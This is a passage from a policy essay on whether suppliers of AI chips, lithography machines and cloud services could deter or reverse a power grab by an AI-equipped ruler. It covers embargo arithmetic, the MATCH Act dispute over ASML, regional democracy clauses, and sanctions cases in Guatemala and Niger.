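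Training new models takes many more accelerators, all working together, so one breakdown can halt the whole job. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. If each server held eight GPUs, that is about nine interruptions a day. Even so, the job spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time on useful training, because software removed the faulty servers and work resumed on others. Cui and colleagues estimate that 5 per cent spare capacity would be enough to keep a large job available 99.9 per cent of the time.

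A ruler with a large fleet could therefore keep training models under an embargo, but the training could not get much bigger. Chips drop out of the most demanding work well before they break. Experts told CNN (*The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout*, 2025) that an accelerator can be used for training for 18 months to three years, and for lighter work for several years after that. Epoch AI examined which chips developers used to train the ten largest models at any time. Among the five designs it could assess from Nvidia's V100 onwards, the median time from a chip's release to the last such model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Developers moved on because they could get better chips, so these figures show how soon a ruler would fall behind. The ruler could still use the old chips to train models as large as those trained on them before.

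An embargo does the most damage when a ruler needs to keep pace with rivals, because the number of machines needed keeps rising. Suppose a ruler starts level with a rival whose computing capacity grows by 50 per cent a year. Even if none of the ruler's machines failed, their capacity would be 30 per cent of the rival's after three years and 13 per cent after five. The rival's newer chips would also do more work for the same electricity. Better software would help the ruler little in keeping up, since the rival can use it too.

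Growth of 50 per cent a year may be a modest assumption. The four largest buyers of AI hardware planned to invest about $670 billion in 2026, up from $380 billion in 2025, according to Zeoli, although not all of that goes on chips.

An embargo can thus leave a ruler's surveillance system running while ruining the ruler's chances of staying at the frontier of AI. Whether that amounts to a check depends on what the ruler wants. A ruler who mainly wants to stay in power at home could tolerate slower progress for a long time, but one who hopes to dominate other countries or fears attack by a rival with better AI could not.

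An American ruler would start with by far the largest stock, and domestic surveillance would need only a small part of it. An embargo by Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would threaten the American lead over China long before it threatened control of American cities. China has a smaller stock but already makes some of its own accelerators, so its *P* is above zero and it may be able to meet its essential needs under any embargo. In a state that rents most of its computing, *S*₀ may be smaller than *R* from the first day, and a chip embargo would prevent the government from buying hardware to replace cloud services that were cut off.

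A freeze on new chips could still matter at home if it came while the ruler was partway through automating the state. A ruler who has replaced a third of the police with machines, and needs three times as many chips to replace them all, would still have to rely on the other two-thirds, who could refuse orders.

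## Would the suppliers act, and for what ends?

A freeze on new chips restrains a half-automated ruler only if the suppliers impose it or the ruler believes they will. Deterrence would be better for everyone, because a ruler who expects the freeze may never attempt the power grab. But supplier governments have good reasons not to carry out such a threat, and some would rather use their leverage for other purposes.

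### When a threat is enough

Let *G* be what a ruler gains by seizing power, and *L* what the ruler loses if suppliers cut off an input and hold firm. Let *q* be the chance, in the ruler's own estimate, that they do both. The threat deters the ruler only if

*qL* > *G*.

Suppose *G* is 10 and *L* is 15. Then *q* must be above 10/15, or two-thirds. If stockpiles halve *L* to 7.5, no value of *q* is enough, because the ruler would accept even a guaranteed loss of 7.5 for a gain of 10.

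This assumes that supplies continue if the ruler holds back. If there is a chance *p* that suppliers will cut the ruler off anyway, restraint saves only the difference, and the condition becomes

(*q* − *p*)*L* > *G*.

With the same figures, *q* must exceed *p* by more than two-thirds, which is impossible once *p* reaches a third. A Chinese leader, who already faces American chip controls, is close to that position. For a state that rents most of its computing, *p* is usually low, and *L* is high and hard to reduce by stockpiling, so the outcome depends almost entirely on *q*.

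Successful threats are easy to overlook because no sanctions follow. The political scientist Daniel Drezner (2003) argues in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has every reason to concede before they start. Most successes should therefore be threats that were never carried out. Governments mostly impose sanctions on targets that have already decided to endure them, so a list of imposed sanctions makes economic pressure look weaker than it is.

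Drezner found strong statistical support for this in disputes over economic and regulatory goals. But a government that drops a tariff to avoid sanctions stays in office, while a leader who abandons a self-coup may lose office and go to prison. *G* is much larger in the second case, so threats probably work less often. It helps if the threatened loss is large. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a study of American foreign aid, cites evidence that threats of severe losses work far better than milder threats.

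Relations between the two governments also matter. Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, argues that adversaries often sanction each other but rarely get concessions, whereas allies are reluctant to use sanctions but can win large concessions when they do. He had argued in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998) that a target that expects further disputes with the sender worries that giving way now will weaken it in the next one.

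By that reasoning, a threat from the Netherlands or South Korea should influence an American president more than the same threat from China, if either ally were willing to make it. But the allies might lose this advantage after a power grab, because a ruler who had just overturned an election would expect years of trouble with democracies and might treat their demands like an adversary's.

### Why suppliers hesitate

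A supplier that cuts off a large customer loses revenue. China provided a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full ban on servicing machines there would reduce revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). TSMC would lose far more by cutting off the United States, because North American customers account for roughly three-quarters of its revenue. Taiwan's government would have to be ready to support the company, and much of the economy around it, for as long as the embargo lasted.

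Several suppliers also rely on the United States to defend them. About 28,500 American troops are stationed in South Korea and some 55,000 in Japan, and the Netherlands depends on the United States through NATO. Taiwan is in the most awkward position because it has the strongest chokepoint and also gets most of its weapons from the United States. Its government would hardly risk its protection against a Chinese invasion over a constitutional dispute in Washington, unless it already expected the new ruler to abandon Taiwan.

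Governments may not agree that a power grab has happened. In June 2012, Paraguay's Congress impeached and removed President Fernando Lugo in about a day. The South American trade bloc Mercosur suspended Paraguay from its meetings, but the Organization of American States (OAS) considered the same events and did not suspend it.

A government can also avoid acting by declining to decide whether a coup has taken place. American law forbids most aid to a government after the army has overthrown an elected leader. When the Egyptian army removed President Mohamed Morsi in July 2013, the Obama administration declined to decide whether this was a coup, and so did not trigger the ban. Daniela Donno found in 2010 that regional organisations were less likely to punish violations of democratic norms when they had competing geopolitical interests or were uncertain about what had happened.

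A ruler can exploit that uncertainty by taking power gradually. Suppose the takeover has ten steps, each worth 1 to the ruler, and suppliers have a 5 per cent chance of answering any one step with the full cut-off, a loss of 15. Each step then brings a gain of 1 against an expected loss of 0.05 × 15 = 0.75, so every step is worth taking. The chance of a cut-off at some point is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, well short of the two-thirds needed to deter a takeover made all at once.

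A ruler who moves in small steps should in principle be easier to deter, since a 7 per cent chance of the full cut-off at each step would be enough. But the ruler would have to believe that suppliers would impose it over one small step.

The chance of an effective cutoff also depends heavily on whether the suppliers compete with one another. Suppose three governments each have a 70 per cent chance of acting, independently of the others. If all three sell the same input, all three must withhold it to cut the ruler off, and the chance of that is 0.7³, or 34 per cent. If each controls a different input that the ruler cannot do without, only one needs to act, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.3³, or 97 per cent.

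Governments watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. A government that acts first might shame the others into following, or its companies might lose their customers to suppliers in the other countries. Still, the arithmetic suggests that the suppliers of blank wafers are a much weaker check than ASML.

The ruler can also retaliate, as China has by restricting rare earth exports and an American ruler could by cutting off cloud services. The American ruler could also threaten to seize foreign companies' factories in the United States. TSMC's investment in Arizona makes the United States less dependent on Taiwan, but it gives that ruler more Taiwanese property to seize.

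### American law and foreign suppliers

Washington can also use export controls to restrain the companies that might act as a check on it. These controls cover some foreign products made with American parts or technology, so they can apply to a sale between two foreign companies. Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign product is generally subject to the controls if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value. The threshold is 10 per cent for sales to a few heavily sanctioned countries, and zero for certain products. Under the *foreign direct product rule*, a product with no American parts can still be subject to the controls if the manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment to make it.

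Suppose a Japanese company sells an etching machine for $10 million, of which $1.5 million is controlled American parts. That 15 per cent share is below the usual threshold, so the parts alone don't mean the company needs an American licence. If the threshold were zero, it would need a licence even if the machine contained only one controlled American valve.

These rules have already made a supplier give up a major customer. In 2020, the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to chips made for the Chinese company Huawei. TSMC uses American tools in its factories, so within months it stopped supplying Huawei, then its second-largest customer.

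Export controls can forbid a sale but cannot compel one, so an American ruler could not use them to order ASML to deliver a machine to Arizona. But the ruler could forbid ASML to sell machines with American technology to anyone else until deliveries to Arizona resumed, and could stop exports of the American parts that go into them. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the United States reserves the right to fine companies that break the rules, cut them off from American technology and even seize their assets.

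When a country imposes sanctions, allied governments can tell their own companies to defy them. In 1982, the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. According to ChinaTalk, European governments ordered the work to resume, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions a few months later.

The European Union had less success in 2018, when it forbade European companies to comply with renewed American sanctions on Iran. Large companies such as the French oil group Total left Iran anyway, because they needed access to American banks and customers more than Iranian business. In 1982, European governments cared enough about the pipeline to make companies defy American sanctions. A government trying to stop ASML from supplying an American ruler would need the same determination, since the company would face penalties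 whichever government it obeyed.

### The MATCH Act dispute

Congress is now considering a law that would use this power against allies openly. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would push allies to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China and several other countries. As introduced in April 2026, it sets a timetable:

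1. Within 60 days, American agencies list the equipment and the factories that the controls should cover. They also begin negotiating with allied governments at once.
2. Within 150 days, the agencies either certify that all the allies that make such equipment have adopted the controls, or name those that have not.
3. For exports from the countries they name, the agencies claim American jurisdiction over the equipment and its components. They also require a licence to service machines in the listed factories, and refuse it.

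The agencies could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the allies were already taking concrete steps. If an ally adopted the controls, Washington could lift the American ones, but it would reimpose them if the ally later weakened its own. Any amount of American content would bring a foreign product under the controls. The bill would also cover foreign products that contain chips presumed to be made with American technology, which includes practically any modern machine.

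Supporters see this as a matter of fairness as well as security. Senator Ricketts's office (2026) argues that American controls are stricter than those of allies, so foreign companies fill the orders that American ones must refuse. Applied Materials and Lam Research cannot service tools in China's most advanced factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still can.

The Dutch government objects to Washington deciding what a Dutch company may sell. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Prime minister Rob Jetten called the US bill to curb ASML's sales "extremely unwise" (People's Daily, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026).

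Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to a Politico report relayed in Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has an interest in protecting ASML's suppliers Zeiss and TRUMPF. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

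The threats have been much milder than the speeches. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that if the US bill to restrict ASML becomes law, the Dutch government plans to ask Washington not to enforce it and to work with the EU to limit the damage, which could include countermeasures. Ministers have not said what the countermeasures would be. The government plans to start with a request even though it controls exports of a machine that American factories cannot buy elsewhere.

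The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023 allows the Union to restrict exports, among other measures, against a country that uses trade to force a policy on a member state. A weighted majority of member states can approve its use, so one government cannot veto it. But because the instrument deals with coercion of Europeans, it would not cover an American ruler who dissolved Congress and left European trade alone. Ordinary EU sanctions require the agreement of every member state.

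The bill's prospects are uncertain. In early December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Days later, Senator Ruben Gallego called the MATCH Act too broad and said it might slip to 2027, as IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that week to lobby against it.

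The dispute suggests that the Dutch government would be slow to use its strongest leverage against the United States. ChinaTalk expects allies to put up with the bill, because they did not break with Washington over its threats to annex Greenland and leave NATO, or over the withdrawal of Fable 5. If that is right, allies might also do little more than protest against a fairly brazen power grab.

But the Netherlands is defending perhaps a fifth of ASML's sales, which is hardly worth an open break with its main ally. The end of American democracy would give it a much stronger reason to act and would make American protection worth less. European governments now lobby senators, who can amend or delay a bill. If a ruler sidelined Congress, allies would have to choose between accepting the ruler's terms and withholding something that mattered.

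### Promises made in advance

One way to raise *q* is to commit to a response before anyone knows which government it will hurt. Several regional organisations have done this with democracy clauses, which set penalties for members whose governments take or keep power unconstitutionally.

| Organisation | Main rules | What triggers them | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercosur | Ushuaia Protocol (1998) | A break in the democratic order | Suspension from meetings, up to loss of rights under the bloc's treaties |
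| Organization of American States | Inter-American Democratic Charter (2001) | An unconstitutional interruption or alteration of democratic rule | Suspension, by a two-thirds vote |
| African Union | Lomé Declaration (2000) and a charter on democracy (2007) | Coups, refusal to leave after losing an election, and constitutional changes that infringe democratic succession | Suspension, and possibly economic sanctions on those responsible |

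There is some evidence that democracy clauses deter coups. Jacob Wobig (2015) found fewer coup attempts in countries covered by these clauses. Jonathan Powell, Trace Lasley and Rebecca Schiel (2016) credited the African Union's rules with part of the decline in African coups. The cause is uncertain, because governments that sign a democracy clause may already be less prone to coups, and the end of the Cold War made coups rarer in many places.

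The clauses do not deter everyone. Between August 2020 and August 2023, soldiers carried out eight successful coups in six African Union members: two each in Mali and Burkina Faso, and one each in Guinea, Sudan, Niger and Gabon.

Enforcement is weakest against leaders already in office. The African Union did not suspend Guinea when its president, Alpha Condé, brought in a new constitution in 2020 and used it to win a third term. It suspended the country only in 2021, when soldiers overthrew him. So the 2007 charter's section on constitutional changes, the part most relevant to a self-coup, had little effect in practice.

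Organisations also do not always enforce their own rules. The same charter bars coup leaders from standing in the elections that restore civilian rule. General Brice Oligui Nguema, who seized power in Gabon in 2023, nevertheless stood for president in April 2025 and won. The African Union lifted Gabon's suspension that month. A plotter elsewhere could reasonably conclude that the penalty for a coup is about two years' suspension, followed by acceptance.

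Suspending a country from meetings would not stop a data centre from running. Mercosur came closest to denying inputs with a second protocol, signed in 2011 but never brought into force, which would let members close borders and limit trade, energy, services and other supplies.

The other difficulty is that none of the countries that dominate lithography, advanced chips or high-bandwidth memory belongs to the OAS, although the United States is a member and accepted its charter. The European Union writes democracy clauses into many agreements with other countries, but has none in force with the United States or China.

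An effective clause for chips would need the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to agree on what counts as a power grab, who decides, and what the ruler must do to get supplies back. It would also have to name its possible targets fairly openly, and the United States could punish any government that signed. Such an agreement would be easiest to reach while American democracy seemed safe, but it would also seem least necessary then.

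### The case for holding on to scarce inputs

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, makes a related argument about the *middle powers*, rich or influential countries that do not build the most advanced AI models. Leicht expects the countries that do build them to pull steadily ahead, and the rest to become customers with little bargaining power. At some point the leading power might want land, a military base or a resource, and the middle powers would have no good way to refuse.

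Leicht thinks lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory, and factories that can test and build what AI systems design would remain scarce if AI made intelligence abundant, and will become more valuable as AI improves. Leicht urges middle powers to screen foreign investment so that they do not sell a robotics factory for a few billion dollars and lose their place in the AI economy for decades. They could also host data centres for American companies in return for the same access to AI models that Americans get.

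In a more ambitious version, allied democracies would build their own frontier model. Leicht estimates that this would take about $500 billion over four years and three million Blackwell-class accelerators. Washington would have to allow Nvidia to sell them most of those accelerators, and to obtain them the allies might have to threaten to slow or divert shipments of lithography machines and memory chips. Leicht thinks the project probably will not happen, because finance ministries would be taking on debt for a speculative venture that the United States could obstruct.

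Holding on to scarce inputs keeps *L* high, and coordinating the countries that hold them would raise *q*. Leicht accepts that the advantage would be limited. The United States would still be in the stronger position, and every threat would give it another reason to build the missing industries at home. It could also retaliate in unrelated areas, for instance by raising tariffs or withholding intelligence from Ukraine and its European supporters. Britain, Japan and South Korea might prefer separate deals with Washington, which would leave any coalition without much of the supply chain.

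Leicht is concerned with keeping middle powers sovereign and giving them access to AI, and an American ruler could offer both. A government that had used its lithography machines to secure guaranteed access to American models would find it harder to use the machines as a check on that ruler, because it would have a good deal to lose by withholding them over a stolen election.

### Using the same leverage for other ends

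A supplier government weighs what it would gain from restoring another country's democracy against what it would lose by trying. Suppose it values a return to democracy at 8 and expects to lose 3 in sales and 4 through retaliation. It acts, because 8 is more than 7. If that country's ruler then offers it a favour worth 2 for staying out, such as a mining concession or a military base, it would lose 9 by acting, so it stays out.

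Usurpers can often make such offers easily because they have no parliament to consult. China, which has already used its rare earths to bargain over trade, might well accept one.

A supplier may even prefer the usurper. After President Idriss Déby of Chad died in April 2021, a group of officers suspended the constitution and installed his son Mahamat. France had long relied on Chad's army to help fight jihadists in the region, and President Emmanuel Macron attended the funeral and offered support. The African Union, which suspended Mali and Guinea after coups that same year, did not suspend Chad.

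Governments can also use economic pressure against a democracy that is defending itself. In July 2025 President Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff on many Brazilian goods and demanded an end to the trial of Jair Bolsonaro, a former president accused of plotting to stay in power after losing the 2022 election. The US Treasury then imposed sanctions on Alexandre de Moraes, the judge overseeing the case. Brazil's Supreme Court still convicted Bolsonaro that September.

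Brazil could bear the tariff because it had other customers for its coffee and beef. If Washington had threatened to cut off the cloud services that Brazil's courts and ministries rent from American companies, the government would have had less time to decide and fewer alternatives. The more a democracy automates its administration with rented computing, the more such a threat could harm it. The services would stop just as quickly whatever the supplier's motives.

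When two people claim to lead a country, a supplier may have to choose between them. In January 2019, the United States recognised Juan Guaidó, the head of Venezuela's National Assembly, as interim president in place of Nicolás Maduro, and gave Guaidó authority over Venezuelan government accounts in American banks. Maduro kept the army and the ministries. A cloud provider could transfer more than bank accounts by giving one side the administrator's password, which would let that side read the files, pay the salaries and lock out the other. If the provider's home government favoured the coup leader, the transfer could help the coup succeed.

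Chokepoints in several countries make it more likely that at least one supplier would act against a usurper, who would have to win over all of them. But they also leave an elected government dependent on every one of those suppliers, any of which could cut off supplies for bad ends.

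## Have outside sanctions stopped seizures of power?

On 25 May 1993 President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala suspended key parts of the constitution, dissolved Congress, dismissed the judges of the two highest courts and began to rule by decree, according to Amnesty International (1993). Foreign governments cut off aid, and Serrano was out of office within a week. Thirty years later soldiers in Niger overthrew an elected president, and neighbouring states imposed far harsher sanctions, but the soldiers outlasted them. Judges, business owners and officers account for much of the difference between the two outcomes, and a ruler with advanced AI might no longer need their work.

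### Guatemala in 1993

The United States cut off economic aid within four days of Serrano's announcement, according to the Center for Global Development's *Déjà Coup and the Forgotten "Autogolpe"* (2009). The European Community suspended its aid a day later, and Japan followed. The United States also threatened to end Guatemala's preferential access to the American market.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Guatemalans and US Put Pressure On President to Restore Democracy* put American aid to Guatemala at $67 million, well under 1 per cent of the country's economy. Exporters had more to lose, because they sold about $200 million of goods a year to the United States. Business organisations said that losing the trade preference could eliminate 100,000 jobs, though they had an interest in a high estimate.

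Judges and election officials were among the first to resist. Supreme Court justices declared the takeover unconstitutional while the United States was still reviewing its aid. The Constitutional Court met in secret and issued its rulings through the press. Serrano wanted an elected assembly to rewrite the constitution, but the electoral tribunal refused to organise the vote. These decisions came too early for aid cuts to explain them well.

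Business leaders took longer. On 28 May the Monitor's reporter could not tell whether they felt strongly enough to press Serrano. A week later their association, CACIF, was the most powerful member of an alliance that included unions and grassroots groups and was negotiating with the army. Martínez (1993), in *After the Honeymoon, What Then?*, explains that business leaders were worried about money. Tourism had collapsed, the currency had lost value, and exporters feared boycotts and the loss of their American trade preferences.

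The army's decision mattered most. The defence minister had backed Serrano, but many officers had not. An anonymous group calling itself the Ethical Officers told journalists that 90 per cent of officers opposed the coup, though nobody could check that figure. A military analyst told Martínez that most officers thought the coup had set back their war against left-wing guerrillas by ten years. The army wanted foreigners to see it as the defender of a democracy, and Serrano had made that impossible. These officers cared about opinion abroad even though the aid cuts barely affected the army, which received only about $270,000 a year in US training aid.

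On 1 June the army removed Serrano and tried to install the vice-president, Gustavo Espina, who had supported the self-coup. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *The Coup Was Military, After All* (1993) argued that this was just the second stage of a military takeover. Warren Christopher, the American secretary of state, then repeated the threat of trade sanctions, and two days later the army and Espina gave way. On 5 June Congress elected Ramiro de León Carpio, the human rights ombudsman and one of the army's fiercest critics. Several countries restored their aid almost immediately.

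The Christian Science Monitor's *Democracy Wins a Round in Guatemala*, a commentary from that week, credits the threat of sanctions with turning the army against Serrano. The timing of Espina's retreat is consistent with that view, but it cannot separate foreign causes from domestic ones, because the business-led alliance was pressing the army in the same days and the Constitutional Court ruled that Espina could not be president. The threat probably persuaded the exporters to join the opposition and gave wavering officers a reason to act sooner. It is much less likely that the threat would have removed a president whom the army and the courts supported.

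Something close to that had happened in Peru a year earlier. President Alberto Fujimori dissolved Congress in April 1992, and the United States suspended most of its aid. But the army stood by Fujimori, and polls showed that most Peruvians approved. He stayed in office, and his only concession was an election for a new congress. Cameron (1998), in *Latin-American Autogolpes*, points out that Fujimori later won re-election, while Serrano, who imitated him, ended up in exile.

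### Niger in 2023

General Abdourahamane Tchiani's presidential guard detained Niger's elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, on 26 July 2023. The army command sided with the guard the next day, saying it wanted to avoid bloodshed. ECOWAS, the bloc of West African states, announced sanctions within four days of the detention, on 30 July, but the army command had already backed the coup.

ECOWAS closed its members' borders with Niger, suspended financial transactions and froze the country's assets, and Nigeria cut off the power lines that supplied 70 per cent of Niger's electricity, according to DW's *Niger*. ECOWAS also threatened to use force. Niger depended on foreigners far more than Guatemala had. Foreign loans and grants funded about 40 per cent of its budget, according to The African (2024). Food, medicine and electricity ran short, and the government defaulted on more than $600 million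 of debt, BNN Bloomberg reported.

Most of this hardship fell on people the junta did not need. Only about a fifth of Nigeriens had electricity at home even before the cut-off. Soldiers could control the capital, Niamey, with rifles and pickup trucks, using fuel but hardly any power from the grid. Nigeria had therefore withheld electricity that the country needed badly but the junta's forces needed very little.

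The sanctions may even have strengthened the junta. By early August 2023 it had consolidated its position in the army and gained support in the cities, "mostly due to economic sanctions and the threat of external military action", according to the Institute for Security Studies' *ECOWAS must look beyond the use of force in Niger*. Resentment of France, the former colonial power, also led people to demonstrate for the junta.

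The coalition behind the ECOWAS sanctions on Niger began to split. Nigeria, which shares a border of about 1,600 kilometres with Niger, was already in financial distress (Crisis Group, 2023). Senators from northern Nigeria, whose voters trade with Niger and often have relatives there, urged their president to use diplomacy rather than soldiers (Crisis Group, 2023). The closed border cost communities on both sides hundreds of millions of dollars in trade, according to DW's *Reopened Nigeria-Niger border promises trade* (2024). Mali and Burkina Faso, where soldiers had also seized power, sided with Niger's junta. In January 2024 all three countries announced that they were leaving ECOWAS.

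ECOWAS lifted the economic sanctions a month later, while the junta still held Bazoum. It gave humanitarian reasons, but Crisis Group sees the decision as partly an admission that the three departures had put the bloc's future in doubt. Nigeria's president, Bola Tinubu, told the other leaders that they had to re-examine their approach to restoring constitutional order, according to The Continent's *Ecowas blinks first in coup belt face-off*.

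By July 2026 the junta had entrenched its rule and dismantled democratic institutions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Niger* (2026). A former Nigerien ambassador says in allAfrica's *Niger's Junta Marks Three Years Amid Rising Violence and Lost Freedoms* (2026) that oil was bringing strong economic growth. On 29 August, soldiers fought the junta's forces across Niamey for several hours. *Le coup d'État manqué au pays rappelle aux dirigeants militaires leurs promesses* (allAfrica, 2026) calls this the regime's greatest challenge since 2023. Tchiani survived, but the army was deeply divided, according to Africa Intelligence's *Tiani holds precarious post-mutiny position* (2026). The economic sanctions had ended two and a half years earlier, so they can hardly explain the mutiny. But Tchiani still depends on soldiers, and some of them were willing to turn on him.

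The table also includes Honduras, where soldiers removed President Manuel Zelaya in June 2009. The Center for Global Development contrasts the weak American response there with the one in Guatemala.

| Case | Outside pressure | Reaction at home | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, 1992 | United States suspended most aid | Army and most of the public backed the president | President stayed and held elections for a new congress |
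| Guatemala, 1993 | Several donors cut aid; United States threatened trade preferences | Courts, business leaders and many officers turned against the president | President fell within a week |
| Honduras, 2009 | United States suspended a small amount of aid at first and made no trade threat | Army, Congress and Supreme Court backed the removal | Ousted president did not return to office |
| Niger, 2023 | Neighbours closed borders, froze assets and cut electricity | Army closed ranks; support grew in the cities | Junta outlasted the sanctions |

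In these four countries, the outcome matched the domestic reaction much more closely than the size of the economic loss. But four well-known cases cannot establish a rule, and Honduras does not help show which factor mattered more, because both outside pressure and domestic opposition were weak there.

### Do sanctions shorten a ruler's time in office?

Marinov (2005), in *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?*, used data covering many countries and decades and found that economic pressure makes leaders more likely to lose power. The study used a fixed-effects logit, a statistical model that compares years with and without sanctions within the same country. This method removes the effects of lasting differences between countries, such as geography, but cannot by itself remove the effects of temporary trouble. A mutiny or a banking crisis may weaken a leader and attract sanctions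 in the same year, which makes the sanctions seem to have weakened the leader.

Licht (2015), in *Hazards or Hassles*, tried to correct for this with a model that allows for the possibility that leaders who face threats or sanctions were already at a different risk of losing office from those who do not. Licht also used better data on how leaders fell. With these changes the effect became considerably smaller, and Licht concludes that sanctions rarely destabilise their targets.

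An average across all leaders can hide a strong effect on some of them. In a 2010 article, Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright divided authoritarian rulers between 1960 and 1997 by type of regime and found that sanctions made personalist rulers more likely to fall, including through coups, but had little effect on party and military regimes. Personalist rulers pay for loyalty with money that often comes from foreign aid and taxes on trade, which sanctions cut. Party and military regimes responded to sanctions by raising other taxes and spending more on rewards and repression.

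A review chapter, *Economic sanctions and political stability and violence in target countries*, reaches the same conclusion about personalist dictators. It adds that sanctions also threaten democratically elected leaders, who can lose the next election when the economy suffers. A leader carrying out a self-coup is leaving that group, because one purpose of a self-coup is to ensure that elections can't remove the leader.

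### Sanctions and coups

*Western Sanctions and Coups d'État* (Langer 2024) covers only coups. Its data span 156 countries from 1972 to 2013, or 5,219 country-years (one country in one year). Sanctions were in force in 1,057 of the 5,219 country-years. Coups were attempted in 183 of the 5,219 (about 3.5 per cent) and succeeded in 86.

Langer asks whether a country under American or European sanctions in one year is more likely to have a coup the next year. The one-year lag matters because coups also provoke sanctions, so in same-year data a coup that led to sanctions could look like a result of them. The table gives the estimated change in the yearly chance of a coup, in percentage points.

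| Years and countries | Adjusted for political conditions? | Any coup attempt | Successful coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–2013, all | No | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| 1972–2013, all | Yes | +0.4 (not significant) | +1.1 (weakly significant) |
| 1972–1991, all | Yes | −2.7 (not significant) | −1.4 (not significant) |
| 1992–2013, all | Yes | +1.7 | +2.1 |
| 1992–2013, without democracies | Yes | +3.6 | +4.1 |

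(The estimates for successful coups can be higher than those for all attempts because they come from a smaller sample that leaves out the failures.)

When Langer adjusts for the political conditions, which include the level of democracy, human rights abuses and civil war, the estimate for coup attempts over the whole period falls from 2.0 points to 0.4. Much of the raw connection may therefore come from trouble the country was already in. Langer argues that the true effect lies between the two figures, because sanctions may worsen repression or conflict, and adjusting for those conditions then hides part of the sanctions' effect. That is a fair point, but it holds only if the model includes everything that leads to both sanctions and coups. The model doesn't measure quarrels among generals, for example, so even 0.4 could be too high.

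The effect also fades. In another version of the model, sanctions raise the yearly chance of a coup by 4.2 percentage points at first, but this increase shrinks by about 0.7 points each year and disappears after about six years. Over that period, sanctions would lead to roughly 15 extra attempts per 100 sanctioned countries (4.2 + 3.5 + 2.8 + 2.1 + 1.4 + 0.7), so most of the rulers would never face one.

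Langer's evidence for the finding about personalist regimes is weaker than it first appears. For the years after 1991, leaving these regimes out reduces the estimate for coup attempts from 1.7 points to 1.0 and makes it statistically insignificant. But leaving out single-party regimes also makes it insignificant, at 1.5. The margin of error on each estimate is about two points either way, which is too wide to distinguish them reliably.

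The effect of sanctions seems to depend on their purpose. Karabulut's conference paper, which covers 1990 to 2015, finds that sanctions meant to promote democracy lead to irregular removals of leaders, such as coups. In Langer's data for the whole period, the connection between sanctions and successful coups disappears when sanctions aimed at democracy or at ending a conflict are excluded.

But removing a usurper does not necessarily undo the power grab. The officers who remove him may keep the new powers for themselves, as Guatemala's army tried to do through Espina. A study that counts coups would record 1 June 1993 as the success and leave out the next four days, which decided whether Guatemala returned to constitutional rule.

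### Why the record is hard to read

Christian von Soest and Michael Wahman studied American and European sanctions against authoritarian states between 1990 and 2010. They found that coups were the events most likely to trigger sanctions, and that those imposing sanctions were more inclined to punish vulnerable regimes than stable ones. Game Theory 101's *Sanctions and Leaders* explains that new leaders are also likely targets, because outsiders are unsure how firmly they hold office and may overestimate what sanctions will do.

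These choices can make useless sanctions look effective. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 100 shaky regimes, each with a 20 per cent chance of falling this year, and 100 solid ones, each with a 5 per cent chance. Foreign governments impose sanctions on 60 of the shaky regimes and 20 of the solid ones, and the sanctions do nothing at all. The expected number of falls is then

- 60 × 0.20 + 20 × 0.05 = 13 of the 80 regimes under sanctions, or 16 per cent;
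- 40 × 0.20 + 80 × 0.05 = 12 of the 120 others, or 10 per cent.

A researcher who compared unstable regimes under sanctions with unstable regimes not under sanctions would find no difference in their risk of falling, but this comparison requires knowing which regimes were unstable. Without accounting for instability, the researcher would wrongly conclude that sanctions raise the risk by six percentage points.

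Successful threats distort the record in the other direction because, as Drezner argued, they leave no sanction to count. Suppose ten leaders plan a self-coup and six abandon it for fear of sanctions. The other four go ahead and are sanctioned, and one gives in. A list of imposed sanctions would show one success in four, although outside pressure stopped seven of the ten. The American threat to Guatemala's trade preferences was probably the most effective part of the pressure on Serrano, but it would not appear on such a list because Washington never had to carry it out.

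The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2022) puts the success rate of sanctions across all kinds of disputes at only about 30 per cent, and notes that targets can usually get what they need from third parties. Nobody can calculate how often the threat of sanctions prevents a power grab, because nobody knows how many leaders considered one and decided against it.

### Sanctions and democracy after a takeover

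Outside pressure may influence what new rulers do even when it doesn't remove them. Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans (2014) compared the aftermath of successful coups before and after 1991. During the Cold War most coups installed lasting regimes, but afterwards most led to competitive elections, and the countries that depended most on Western aid held them soonest. This is some of the better evidence that dependence restrains usurpers, though it concerns aid money rather than goods, and a coup leader can stand in the election and win it.

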